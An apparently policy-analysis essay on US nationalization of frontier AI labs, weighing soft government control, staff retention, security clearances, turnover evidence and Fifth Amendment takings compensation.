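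A more recent case, U.S. Steel, is closer to what might happen at a lab. In 2025 the government obtained a "golden share" in the company, which gives it special powers over the company's decisions. Thierer reports that the administration used it to stop U.S. Steel from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. A government that owned an AI lab might similarly keep an outdated data center open to save jobs, or favor chips from Intel because it owns Intel stock. He also fears that officials would influence what the models tell the public.

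These harms would last, and they could outweigh the gain from pooled chips even after a perfect handover. But Kahn's airlines and U.S. Steel sold to the public, and much of the harm came from protecting companies or jobs that customers would not have supported. A research project with one goal and one customer might avoid some of that. However, private labs can see that their models are getting worse when customers leave, and the project would lack that signal.

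The R Street Institute rejects partial ownership as firmly as a full takeover. In *The Sanders AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Is a Death Sentence*, it predicts that Senator Bernie Sanders's plan for half ownership would give China the lead. Ma (2026) reports in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* that David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI czar, also warned against equity stakes in June, while Trump was speaking favorably of them.

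### Control without conversion

Supporters of a more gradual approach think a government can get most of what it wants without owning the labs. It probably cares most about whether the military can use the best models, whether foreign spies can steal them, and who may obtain the most dangerous ones. It has little reason to run a lab's commercial business, such as selling a writing assistant to law firms. It could require tests before release, restrict customers, set security rules or vet employees, and tighten each measure until it was satisfied. If those measures failed, it could still buy shares or ask for board seats.

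Soft nationalization is attractive because it avoids most of the disruption a takeover would cause. Researchers keep their employer and stock, and investors keep paying for chips. The government doesn't have to buy Anthropic's shares for $2 trillion or separate DeepMind from the rest of Google. It can also reverse a mistaken rule, whereas it could not easily reassemble a research team that had scattered after a takeover.

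Several of these measures appeared in 2026. The harshest was the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. Reason's *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us* (2026) says the designation would have forced Amazon, Google and Nvidia, among others, to stop doing business with the company. Those three supply much of Anthropic's computing power, so this purchasing rule could have harmed the company as much as a seizure would.

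The June order on voluntary testing and the temporary restriction on Fable 5 were milder. In *Locked Down*, Leicht describes a wider movement in the same direction, with officials considering whether to limit open-source AI, restrict the newest models to trusted partners and give intelligence agencies more control over AI policy. He attributes this to small decisions and hurried reactions rather than a grand plan.

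Government shareholding had gone further in other industries than in AI. The libertarian magazine Reason argues that stakes like the one in Intel already amount to nationalization. Its article *No One Can Control the Future* (2026) says that the right, in the name of national security, and the left, in the name of democracy, both want Washington to have shares, board seats and vetoes. By early December the government had not publicly put a director on a frontier lab's board or transferred one lab's chips to another.

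However, soft nationalization would lose most of the gain in speed because separate labs would not pool their chips. Officials could favor one lab by pressing chip suppliers to serve it first. jhallard expects such changes to take months or years because they depend on chip orders, but thinks reassigning an existing data center could take only weeks. Reassignment is quick because it takes property from the company using the data center, and that company would expect payment.

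Gradual control may also cause some of the damage it is meant to avoid. The scenario of self-defeating coercion starts with a contract dispute and an order to retrain a model, both well short of a takeover. If staff resent every new demand, a lab might lose more people over five years of escalating rules than in one announced transfer on generous terms. Regulators can also stop a lab from releasing a model, but they can't make researchers discover a better one. And they would rely on test scores and compliance reports, which reveal little about how quickly a lab is improving.

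The gradual approach would probably satisfy a government that was moderately worried about AI. But a government that believed a single company was about to build a system more powerful than the state would be much less deterred by legal and financial obstacles. Soft nationalization may then be a stage on the way to conversion, and it would cause losses before the takeover caused its own.

### Public ownership without the race

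Bruce Schneier, a security expert, and Nathan E. Sanders argued on Schneier on Security in August 2026 that the public should own the labs even if the takeover slows them down. They want the government to step in only if the market rejects OpenAI and Anthropic. They think this could happen because a frontier model is expensive to train and loses its value within months, while Chinese and open-source developers give away models that are only a little worse.

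Their plan would separate the research laboratory from the data centers, which would run like a public water or electricity utility under local or regional ownership. The laboratory would aim to make AI useful and stop pursuing artificial general intelligence, which Schneier and Nathan Sanders call fanciful. It would also train fewer large models, because it would no longer need to impress investors. Executives would get no golden parachutes, researchers would earn civil-service pay, and anyone unhappy with those terms could leave.

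Waiting for a market failure would reduce several transition costs. Compensation normally follows market value, so the government would pay far less for a company whose shares had collapsed. Investors who might have fled a takeover would already have left, and fewer private labs would be offering the staff high salaries. But the plan depends on an event that may not happen. Anthropic's collapse looks distant after its successful share sale in November, though one listing doesn't prove the business will last.

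Schneier and Nathan Sanders say the two companies are worth saving partly because their scientists are remarkably talented, but they accept a pay cut that would drive many of those scientists away. The loss matters less to them because they want a reliable public service more than the world's best model. A smaller team could probably keep existing models running, but the plan also relies on the laboratory for new ideas.

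Jacobin's *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also made the argument about bailouts, saying that if taxpayers rescue the industry, they should own it. Fortune (2026) made a similar point against buying stakes in labs that were losing billions, calling such a purchase "a bailout in a blazer". It also quoted Alex Karp, head of the military software company Palantir, warning other executives that supporters of nationalizing the labs had the momentum.

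Spencer Ackerman, a national security journalist, wants the government to nationalize the AI companies without waiting for them to fail. In October, in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), he compared AI to a weapon of mass destruction and argued that a few billionaires should not control it. Many readers took this as a call for a bailout, and one told him how much France had paid for the companies it nationalized in the 1980s. Ackerman replied in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) that the owners should get nothing.

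Ackerman had described a method a year earlier, in Forever Wars' *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*. When the labs asked for help, the government would use the Defense Production Act to dictate contract prices just above confiscatory levels, and might put the companies into receivership. He acknowledged that the Supreme Court stopped President Harry Truman from seizing the steel industry in 1952, and that Congress let the act's power to requisition property lapse the next year. He wanted Congress to restore that power and suggested that a threat to add justices might persuade the Court to abandon its ruling.

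Ackerman's proposal would nominally cost the Treasury the least but would probably provoke the longest fight. Owners who expect no compensation have no reason to cooperate, and employees whose stock became worthless would have little reason to stay. Ackerman might accept both results, since he praises a researcher who quit Anthropic over the danger of its work. He, Schneier and Nathan Sanders would not consider a slower project a failure. Their plans would still reduce the American lead, and anyone who thinks China would use the time to build a dangerous system first will object, however the government treated the owners.

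### Questions that evidence could settle

Better evidence can narrow most of the disagreements, though it can't settle how much a lead over China is worth or whether the world would be better off with slower AI. Much depends on how many important researchers would resign, where they could go and how much of their work AI systems could do. The price also matters, because the government might owe a lab's full market value, or far less if it took only the control shares. Owners would sue in either case, but a lawsuit would delay research only if a judge halted the transfer instead of awarding money afterwards.

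Investors might stop paying for new data centers once they expected a takeover, and the Treasury would then have to replace their money quickly enough to keep construction going. Engineers might restart a training run from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the unfinished model, within days of a handover, or a move to secure buildings might delay them for months. Some of these delays would overlap, so their sum would overstate the total. It is unclear whether the total delay, together with any lasting loss of pace, would exceed the roughly eight months gained from pooling chips.

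## Whether the researchers would stay

No form of conversion would let the government force researchers to stay. The Thirteenth Amendment prohibits slavery and involuntary servitude except as punishment for a crime. In *Bailey v. Alabama* (1911), the Supreme Court used it to strike down a law that in effect sent workers to prison for taking an advance on their wages and then quitting. American courts also refuse to order people to perform personal services. If a researcher broke an employment contract, the government could sue for money but could not make the researcher return to work.

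Conscription is the main exception. The Supreme Court upheld the military draft in 1918, and in 1950 Congress passed a draft for doctors. It could also draft AI researchers, but it couldn't force them to have good ideas.

Noncompete agreements would not help the government either. Section 16600 of California's Business and Professions Code makes them void, and OpenAI and Anthropic are both in San Francisco. The code has an exception for people who sell their stake in a business and agree not to compete with the buyer. Founders might sign such an agreement in a friendly sale but would have no reason to sign one in a forced taking. Congress could override California's law, but staff who expected a ban on changing jobs might resign before it took effect. Trade-secret law stops departing staff from taking code and documents, but they keep their skills.

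### Which departures would cost most

A lab can replace a researcher fairly easily if colleagues know the same things or can look them up. Tacit knowledge is harder to replace. An engineer may be the only one who remembers why an old experiment failed, or who knows which warnings during a training run are harmless. If that engineer leaves, the team may spend weeks relearning these things.

The risk of losing knowledge when researchers leave depends on how many people share it. If each engineer has a one-in-three chance of leaving and only one understands a system, the lab has a one-in-three chance of losing that understanding. If three understand it and decide independently, the chance that all three leave is one in 27. But colleagues often leave together. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports that the Nobel laureate John Jumper left DeepMind for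 Anthropic in June and that two colleagues from AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein-structure project, soon followed. Thirteen of the AlphaFold2 paper's 29 authors have now left the company.

Teams also have knowledge that no single member has. *Organizational Mismatch* (J. Daniel Kim, 2020) cites studies in which the unexpected loss of one member greatly reduced the long-run performance of start-up founding teams and groups of inventors. jhallard points to Meta, which hired researchers from DeepMind and OpenAI for tens of millions of dollars each but had not caught up with the leading labs by early 2026.

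The number of resignations would therefore be a poor measure of the delay. Losing 300 salespeople might not slow research at all, whereas losing the five people who run pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) could halt it. The government would need to identify those five before it announced anything, and it would have to ask the managers of the company it was about to take over. Pay is a rough guide to a researcher's importance, since jhallard estimates that a researcher in the top 1 percent may earn 50 times as much as one at the 75th percentile.

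### Pay and unvested shares

The General Schedule, the pay scale for most professional civil servants, has a maximum of just under $200,000 a year in 2026. Congress lets some agencies pay specialists more, but still far less than the labs pay. Much of a lab employee's pay is stock that vests, meaning the employee earns it gradually by staying.

IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* reports, from the company's S-1, that Anthropic's outstanding stock options on June 30 were worth $98.2 billion more than it would cost to exercise them. About $50.1 billion of that had vested. The unvested $48.1 billion averages about $9 million for each of the company's 5,300 employees, although the filing doesn't break the total down by person and early employees probably hold far more than recent ones.

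Newer staff mostly receive restricted stock units, which are promises of shares. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus*, Anthropic has yet to record $23.7 billion of expense on these units, most of which vest over four years. That is about $4.5 million per employee. Spread over the period in which Anthropic expects to record the expense, it is roughly $2 million a year, ten times the top General Schedule salary. The gap is probably wider at market prices, because accountants value the units on the day the company grants them. Anthropic bought back shares at about $26 in April and sold new ones at $83 in November.

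Staff would have little financial reason to stay if a takeover canceled their unvested awards or paid them all out at once. The obvious remedy is to turn the awards into cash payments on the original schedule. For Anthropic, this would cost at least $72 billion at the filing's mid-2026 values, or under 4 percent of the company's value after its listing. The labs already make similar payments to keep staff from leaving for rivals. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI has paid retention bonuses of up to $1.5 million.

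A contractor-operated laboratory would avoid the civil-service pay scale. Federal law limits how much of a contract employee's pay the government will reimburse, to $671,000 in 2025, but the contractor may pay more from its own funds, and agencies can make exceptions for scientists and engineers whose skills they need. The greater obstacle is political, because members of Congress would have to defend paying some contract employees several million dollars a year.

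Money also matters less to people who already have plenty. jhallard says a surprising share of the core researchers are worth tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. More will soon be able to turn shares into cash. According to IBTimes UK, many Anthropic employees could transfer 10 percent of their holdings on the first day of trading and may transfer another 35 percent after the company publishes its 2026 results. Those results should come out in early 2027, about when the president's Super Intelligence Force is due to report. By then, a retention payment that would have kept most of the staff in 2025 may keep fewer of them.

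### Objections to the work

Some researchers would leave regardless of pay because they object to military work. The best-documented case came after OpenAI agreed in early 2026 to supply the Pentagon. Staff protested, and Nolan (2026) reports in *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon* that the company reopened a deal that Altman, its chief executive, called "opportunistic and sloppy". The Information reports that the revised contract barred the use of OpenAI's models for domestic surveillance with commercially obtained data, and that Altman and two colleagues tried to calm employees by explaining the terms.

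Caitlin Kalinowski resigned a few days later anyway. She wrote that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorization were "lines that deserved more deliberation than they got", according to Fortune (2026). Michigan Public's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026) identifies her as a senior member of the robotics team who worked on hardware. One public resignation, by someone who did not train language models, is a small loss for a company of OpenAI's size. But the staff were objecting to a contract, which OpenAI could and did change. In a government project, the government would be both customer and employer, so staff would have no company to negotiate with it on their behalf.

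Staff reactions would probably differ between labs. Anthropic has presumably attracted people who agree with its limits on military use, so an order to drop those limits would offend more of its staff than the same order would at xAI.

A project built for speed would also face objections over safety. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article, reports that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies can no longer safely release their most powerful internal models, and that some want to stop training new ones entirely. These people might refuse to join a race with China even if the project had nothing to do with weapons. Others might welcome government control because they distrust competition between companies. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September with a warning about the danger of its work, argued for more coordination between companies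 and governments, according to Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* If the government promised to slow down when its safety staff asked, it might keep some researchers who would leave a project committed to winning the race.

Secrecy could drive out a third group. Nolan links some of the recent departures from DeepMind to its stricter rules on publishing, including a six-month embargo on some papers, and to its shift from open-ended research to work on Google's products. Classified work would restrict publication much further.

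A contractor-operated laboratory would do little about any of this, because the government would still choose the goals. The project could do more by letting staff decline weapons work, keeping that work in a separate division and limiting it by statute, which officials could not waive as easily as a contract term. However, an engineer who improves a general-purpose model also improves whatever the Pentagon builds with it, so some staff would not accept the distinction between weapons work and other work.

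### Clearances and citizenship

Executive Order 12968, issued in 1995, normally limits security clearances to American citizens. Noncitizens with rare skills can get limited access to material classified as Secret, but not Top Secret. Dual citizens are eligible, though foreign ties may lengthen the investigation.

A clearance requirement could exclude a large part of a lab's research staff. MacroPolo, a think tank that tracked AI researchers, studied researchers whose papers were accepted by a leading conference in 2022. Of those working at American institutions, 37 percent had taken their first degree in the United States and 38 percent in China. The share who could not hold a clearance is lower than the share who took their first degree abroad, because many have since become citizens and the sample includes universities. jhallard says only that a "meaningful share" of lab employees hold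 work visas or dual citizenship.

Eligible staff would have to wait for Top Secret clearances, which took around eight months for contractor employees in 2025. Pooling three labs' chips would save about the same amount of time, so the project would lose that whole gain if it kept every uncleared researcher away from its models until they were cleared. It could shorten the delay by granting interim clearances, starting investigations before the transfer, or leaving most research unclassified and protecting only the model weights and the most valuable methods.

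The Manhattan Project made exceptions for noncitizens. Enrico Fermi led the team that built the first nuclear reactor in December 1942, a year and a half before he became an American citizen. But the project also cleared Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British delegation, who gave the bomb's design to the Soviet Union. A modern project would face the same choice with its Chinese-born researchers. Excluding them would mean losing some of its best people, while admitting them would weaken the argument that a government project is needed to keep Chinese spies out.

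An exclusion would also do the most harm to people who have little time to find another job. A worker on an H-1B visa, the usual visa for skilled foreign staff, generally has up to 60 days after a job ends to find a new sponsor or leave the country. jhallard suggests that the government could use visas to steer researchers, with faster renewals for those at approved labs. That would keep some people in the project, but they could not safely complain.

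### How many people leave after a change of control

No government has taken over a frontier AI lab, but thousands of companies have bought technology start-ups whose staff had no say in the sale. Kim used US Census records to follow 230,000 people who worked at 3,700 start-ups bought between 1990 and 2011. He compared them with regular hires who joined the same buyers in the same year, matched by earnings, age and gender. Within a year, 34 percent of the acquired workers had left, compared with 12 percent of the regular hires. The gap narrowed over the next two years, which suggests that most of the people who disliked the new employer left quickly.

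Kim attributes this mainly to a poor fit between the two organizations. He rated each company by how often its former staff had moved on to other start-ups, and found that acquired workers were more likely to leave when their old company scored higher than the buyer. The same mismatch had almost no effect on whether people who had chosen to join the buyer left. A move from a frontier lab to a federal agency would probably be a bigger mismatch than most in his sample.

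The best-paid quarter of acquired workers were especially likely to leave, but only from the second year. Kim suspects they were waiting for stock to vest. If he is right, retention payments work while they last, and a government project could look stable for a year before losing its most valuable people.

Kim's data do not distinguish resignations from dismissals, and buyers who wanted only a start-up's technology may have dismissed some of its staff. Kim tried to rule this out by studying only workers who stayed at least two quarters. He also found that leavers were no more likely to become unemployed than ordinary hires who left, and that staff of start-ups with patents did not leave at a higher rate. So most of the 34 percent probably chose to leave. At that rate, Anthropic would lose about 1,800 of its 5,300 employees in the first year. About 9 percent of engineers at the largest technology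 companies leave in a year, according to the venture capital firm SignalFire (2026). If Anthropic lost staff at that lower rate, fewer than 500 would leave.

A government could influence where it fell in this range. Kim (2024), in *Startup Acquisitions as a Hiring Strategy*, reports smaller differences in turnover where the founders stayed and where the buyer kept the start-up as a separate unit. His article *The Challenge of Retaining Startup Talent After an Acquisition* (2024) says that forced relocation also affects retention. These findings favor a contractor-operated laboratory that keeps the old managers and offices. They count against Aschenbrenner's plan for a merged lab at a secure site, although a merger would gain the most computing power. Experienced buyers also did better, with slightly lower turnover for each earlier acquisition, but the federal government would be doing this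 for the first time.

OpenAI's employees showed in November 2023 how quickly most of a lab's staff can threaten to leave. Three days after the board dismissed Altman, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter saying they might leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and brought him back. He returned within the week. But signing carried little risk, and refusing may have carried more when almost everyone else was signing. Microsoft had promised jobs to all of them and already had the chips and access to OpenAI's technology. The employees also stood to lose a planned sale of their shares if the company collapsed. If the government converted every lab, staff would not have an offer like Microsoft's, so the letter is better evidence of how well they can organize than of how many would leave.

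PDVSA, Venezuela's oil company, already belonged to the state when it lost close to half its workforce. In December 2002, managers and workers joined a strike intended to force out President Hugo Chávez, and he dismissed about 18,000 of them. Oil production fell from roughly three million barrels a day to less than one million by January. Most of it came back within the year, but by most outside estimates it never fully returned to its earlier level. The dismissals don't explain the whole decline, because the government also took money from PDVSA that might have paid for new wells. The quick recovery shows that the remaining staff could run existing equipment. The equivalent at an AI lab would be serving customers with the current model. Building the next model takes more of the kind of expertise that PDVSA permanently lost.

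Ordinary turnover at the labs gives some idea of how loyal their staff are now. The latest comparable retention rates come from SignalFire's 2025 report. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* explains that they measure the share of people hired between 2021 and early 2023 who were still there two years later. The rates were 80 percent at Anthropic, 78 percent at DeepMind, 67 percent at OpenAI and 64 percent at Meta.

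Newer data from Zeki, a British firm that tracks 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies, suggest that DeepMind has since become less successful at attracting and keeping staff. Nolan reports that DeepMind hired about 12 people for each one who left in spring 2023, but only about two in the third quarter of 2026. The ratio for 2025 was 22 at Anthropic, 5.7 at OpenAI and 3 at Meta. These ratios partly reflect how fast each company was growing, so they can't be read as retention rates. They do suggest that a takeover would disturb a more settled staff at Anthropic than at DeepMind, where several well-known researchers were already leaving.

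### Where leavers could go

If the government took over one lab, its staff could join another. Zeki found that of the people who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25 percent went to Anthropic, 21 percent to Meta and 14 percent to OpenAI. Such departures would be the worst case for the project, which might end up behind the companies it was supposed to overtake. The harm to the country would be mild, because the researchers would still be working on American AI with plenty of chips.

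If the government took over all four leading labs, Meta, Microsoft and start-ups would still be hiring. Singh cites The Economist's count of 29 independent research start-ups, or "neolabs", founded over two years, which together raised $23 billion. The largest can pay researchers well. Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, has raised $8 billion. In August, Jeff Dean, Google's longtime chief scientist, left with three other senior researchers to start a company called Discovery Loop.

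These start-ups could absorb many of the most important people but could not give them what they need to compete at the frontier. The whole $23 billion is less than a third of what Anthropic must pay for computing in the next twelve months. Fortune (2026) reported in January that such labs struggle to match the cash pay of larger companies and that recruits may see their stock as riskier. They also have trouble keeping their founders. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reports that four co-founders left Thinking Machines, one of the best-funded start-ups, within a year. The latest went back to OpenAI. If the government owned OpenAI, some people like her might still return because it had the chips.

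A ban on private frontier training would close off most of these options. Researchers could still build smaller models, work in robotics or teach. Those who wanted to train the largest models would have to join the project or leave the country. Kim's reasoning implies that more would stay, since people with fewer alternatives are less likely to quit. But some would stay unwillingly and might do as little work as they could.

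Leaving the country is easier for a researcher than for a lab. Many DeepMind staff already live in London, where the company has its headquarters. David Silver, a former DeepMind researcher, has founded Ineffable Intelligence there with $1.1 billion in initial funding. France has Mistral, and Nolan also mentions Sakana AI, Sarvam AI and ByteDance as growing employers in Asia. Visas are unlikely to stop a leading researcher. Britain's Global Talent visa doesn't require a job offer, and in 2025 China introduced a visa for young scientists that doesn't require a sponsoring employer. When Canada offered work permits to 10,000 holders of American H-1B visas in 2023, applicants filled the quota within two days.

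Foreign labs have far fewer chips, which would limit what researchers who left could achieve there. But they could pass on their knowledge of methods, and a rival with less computing power has the most to gain from methods that save it. Some of Venezuela's former oil staff similarly moved to Colombia and helped raise its oil production. The US government could try to stop this. In October 2022 it required Americans to get a license before helping certain Chinese factories make advanced chips, and many stopped working there. A similar rule for AI would bind citizens and permanent residents, but not the foreign researchers whom the project had turned away.

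### Whether an emergency would attract people

Supporters of a government project can answer that it could also attract researchers. In 1943 many of the best physicists in America moved to a remote site in New Mexico for modest pay, under military censorship, because they feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. If the public came to believe that China was close to a dangerous system, researchers might volunteer for a national project, including some who would refuse today.

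The Manhattan Project's physicists bargained over terms. The army first planned to make them officers, but several refused, so the University of California ran Los Alamos as a civilian contractor. Their commitment also depended on the emergency. Joseph Rotblat left in late 1944 after he learned that Germany had no serious bomb program, and many others went back to their universities within months after the war ended.

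AI researchers would be giving up more than a physicist did in 1943, who left a professor's salary when the war had already interrupted most other research. Today's researchers also disagree about the emergency, which some see as China and others as the technology itself. Ya Libnan reported that on November 30 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both published proposals for limits on AI development. An outside emergency, such as a Chinese attack, could therefore bring in recruits quickly, but a takeover justified only by the wish to move faster would have much less appeal.

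### Whether AI could replace the people who leave

Automation could reduce all of these losses. Anthropic said in September that its model Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that Claude wrote 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September, and that the average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Zvi reads the S-1 as saying the company's core plan is to have its models improve their successors.

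If a fraction *d* of the staff leaves and AI does a fraction *a* of the work without staff, the lab loses *d* × (1 − *a*) of its output. If *d* is Kim's 34 percent, the lab loses 34 percent of its output with no automation and 25 percent with Claude doing 26 percent of the work. It would lose about 7 percent if AI's share reached 80 percent.

This is optimistic because it treats every departing employee as average, although the people with the most options are often the most important. It also optimistically assumes that Claude's share of the work would continue without the people who left. By Anthropic's definition, Claude leads research under human supervision, so losing a supervisor could also stop some of the automated work.

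The 26 percent figure is also uncertain. Anthropic measured its own research, used its own models to make the ratings, and has a commercial interest in a high number. The figure also measures a share of the work, which is not the same as a share of the progress. One person may spend an afternoon choosing which experiment deserves a month of computing time, and that choice may matter more than all the code that follows. Lines of code are an even weaker measure, since a model can write 45 times as much code without making research 45 times faster.

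Anthropic's hiring suggests it still needs people. IBTimes UK reports that its workforce grew by about 170 percent in the year to September, while its models were taking over most of the coding. Some of the new employees sell and support products, but research and engineering staff have also grown by about 152 percent a year since 2022, according to Zeki. So far the company has used automation to do more research rather than employ fewer researchers, though it might manage with fewer if it had to. The rise from under 1 percent to 26 percent took only six months, so a takeover in late 2027 could depend on far fewer people than one in early 2027.

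Alignment researchers may be the first to resign. A project that replaced them with Claude would rely on the model to check its own work. According to Ya Libnan, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has confirmed that the company recently postponed training its next model by six weeks and pushed back its release schedule. If the people who argued for such delays had left, the project might move faster for a while but have fewer staff able to notice when it should stop.

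## What the government would owe the owners

The government can make a lab's owners sell, though it can't make the researchers stay. It must take the property for public use and pay just compensation. Courts read "public use" broadly. In *Kelo v. City of New London* (2005), the Supreme Court let a city take people's homes for a private redevelopment, and a national AI project would be easier to justify. If someone with the authority to order a taking did so, the main dispute with the owners would be over how much to pay them.

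### What counts as property

The Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause requires the government to pay for movable goods it takes, as well as land. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court held that making raisin growers hand over part of their crop to keep prices up was a taking, and that the government had to pay for the raisins. The same rule applies to a lab's chips and servers, and shares in the company are property too.

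Model weights are harder to classify. In *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, Musser (2026) explains that copyright doesn't cover them, because they are produced by a mathematical process rather than a human author, and that patents fit few of the methods behind them. Labs therefore rely on trade-secret law, which protects valuable information only while the owner keeps it secret.

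The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that a trade secret can be property under the Takings Clause. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency test data on its pesticides, and the agency wanted to use the data to assess rival products. The Court allowed a claim for data submitted while a statute guaranteed confidentiality, but not for data submitted without that guarantee. A lab that shows the government an unreleased model under June's voluntary testing process would therefore want a written guarantee of confidentiality.

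If the government took Anthropic's shares, it would pay indirectly for the staff, because investors value the company partly on the assumption that its researchers will keep working there. But it would not acquire the staff, who are not property. If a third of them left in the first year, as in Kim's sample of acquired start-ups, the Treasury would have paid for work it never received, and it couldn't recover the money from the shareholders.

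When the government takes a company's property, outsiders who lose valuable contracts as a result normally get no compensation. During the First World War, the government requisitioned a steel company's entire 1918 output of steel plate, and a customer, Omnia, lost its contract to buy some of that steel below the market price. The Supreme Court denied Omnia compensation in *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923) because it held that the government had taken the steel but had only prevented the contract from being carried out.

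If the government took Anthropic's weights and left the company with its computing commitments, the cloud providers could seek payment from the company, but under *Omnia* they would probably get nothing from the Treasury. If the government also took their data centers, it would have to pay for them.

### How courts set the price

Market value is what a willing buyer would pay a willing seller, but under *United States v. Miller* (1943), the government doesn't always have to pay all of it. The government had decided to move a railroad to make way for a dam in California, and nearby land rose in value because of the project. The Court held that owners whose land was probably part of the project from the start couldn't charge the government for that rise. It applied similar reasoning in *United States v. Cors* (1949) to a tugboat whose price had risen because the government was buying so many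 tugs during the war.

The rule can also favor owners. The Court wrote in *United States v. Virginia Electric & Power Co.* (1961) that it would be unjust for the government to lower a property's value by threatening to take it and then pay the reduced price. A court valuing a lab would therefore have to estimate what its shares would have been worth if nobody had expected a takeover.

Separating a takeover's effect on a share price from other changes is difficult when the price moves as much as Anthropic's. CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades* gives a low of $73.85 on November 25 and a record of $122.18 on December 3. CNA's figures imply about 13.3 billion shares, so the company's value rose from about $985 billion to $1.63 trillion in eight days, with no takeover announced. If the government had announced one in that period, both sides would have hired economists to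 argue over how much of the $645 billion increase the announcement caused.

They would also disagree about when the threat began. The Pentagon first threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic in February, around the time the company raised money at a $380 billion valuation (Fortune, 2026). By May, a new funding round valued it at $965 billion (Inquisitr, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range*, 2026). Owners would struggle to prove from that rise that the threat had hurt them, though they could argue that the value would otherwise have risen faster.

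Ordinary regulation also makes it harder to estimate what the owners are owed. *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) identified the government's ability to shut the company down as a problem for investors. A court would count the effect of lawful restrictions, because they would bind any buyer. It would try to exclude the effect of restrictions that officials had imposed to make a later purchase cheaper. Anthropic's owners would probably argue that the Pentagon's supply-chain designation was one of these, citing the district court's finding of retaliation. The government would cite the appeals panel's decision a month later to uphold the designation.

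Some of a lab's value may come from the government itself. In *United States v. Fuller* (1973), the Supreme Court held that the government, when it took ranchers' land, did not have to pay for the value added by their permits to graze cattle on nearby federal land. The government might likewise refuse to pay for whatever a lab gains from federal contracts, or from export controls that keep chips away from its foreign rivals. The analogy is loose, though, because the ranchers had no right to keep their permits, and Anthropic earns its money mainly from private customers.

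### What a temporary seizure would cost

The government would owe rent, and possibly much more, if it took a lab for a year or two and promised to give it back. In 1942 the army took over the Kimball Laundry Company's plant in Omaha and kept it for more than three years. The company had no other plant, so it stopped serving its customers. In *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the government owed the company for any lasting loss of those customers as well as for the use of the building. An owner who loses a building permanently can usually reopen elsewhere and keep the customers, but Kimball had to wait for its building while its customers found other laundries.

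An AI lab would lose customers in the same way, and its models would also go out of date. If the government used Anthropic for classified research for 18 months and then returned it, the weights taken at the start would be worth very little. The company would have a competitive successor only if the project had trained one and was willing to hand it over. A court would have to decide whether losing a place at the frontier is like losing a laundry's customers. If so, compensation for a temporary seizure could approach the price of the whole company.

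The government may also have to cover operating losses. In 1943 it seized coal mines to prevent a strike and kept the Pewee Coal Company's mine for more than five months. In *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951), a divided Supreme Court awarded the company $2,241.26, its loss from a wage increase the government had ordered. Four of the five justices in the majority thought the government should bear all the losses of a business it seizes. The fifth would have charged the government only for losses caused by its own decisions.

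Such decisions could be expensive at Anthropic. Excluding accounting charges, the company lost under $10 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to figures in Anews' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026). If the government stopped commercial sales, almost no revenue would remain to help pay for the year's $70 billion of computing. Even on the fifth justice's narrower view, the government would have to cover most of that shortfall.

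### When lesser controls become a taking

A government that regulates a lab without taking it over usually owes nothing. Courts mostly judge such cases by the test from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978). They weigh how much value the owner loses, whether the rule upsets expectations on which the owner reasonably invested, and how closely the government's action resembles a seizure. The railroad in that case got no compensation for losing the chance to build an office tower above Grand Central Terminal, partly because it could still run the station at a profit.

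xAI is now trying to use the test against AB 2013, a California law that requires AI developers to publish a high-level summary of their training data. xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC’s Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) contains two takings arguments. One is that a trade secret consists of the right to keep others out, so a law that makes the secret public appropriates it outright, and a court needn't weigh anything. The other is that AB 2013 fails the *Penn Central* test, because xAI began investing in its data in early 2023, a year before legislators introduced the bill, and competitors would gain more from the disclosures than consumers would.

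Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, is skeptical of both arguments. He knows of no case in which the outright-appropriation argument has succeeded for a trade secret, and he doubts that a high-level summary would reveal one, since a company can say that it filters its data without explaining how. California can also present disclosure as a condition of doing business in the state, though Hattingh concedes that this defense is weaker for models released before the law existed. On the expectations argument, he argues that a company entering such a new industry should have expected regulation.

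On March 4, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues. According to PPC Land (2026), he accepted that datasets could be trade secrets but found that xAI had relied on generalities and hadn't shown that its own data or cleaning methods were distinctive. xAI appealed. Atkins (2026) reports in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* that the appeals judges also seemed skeptical at a November 18 hearing, citing recent decisions that upheld disclosure laws on drug prices and climate.

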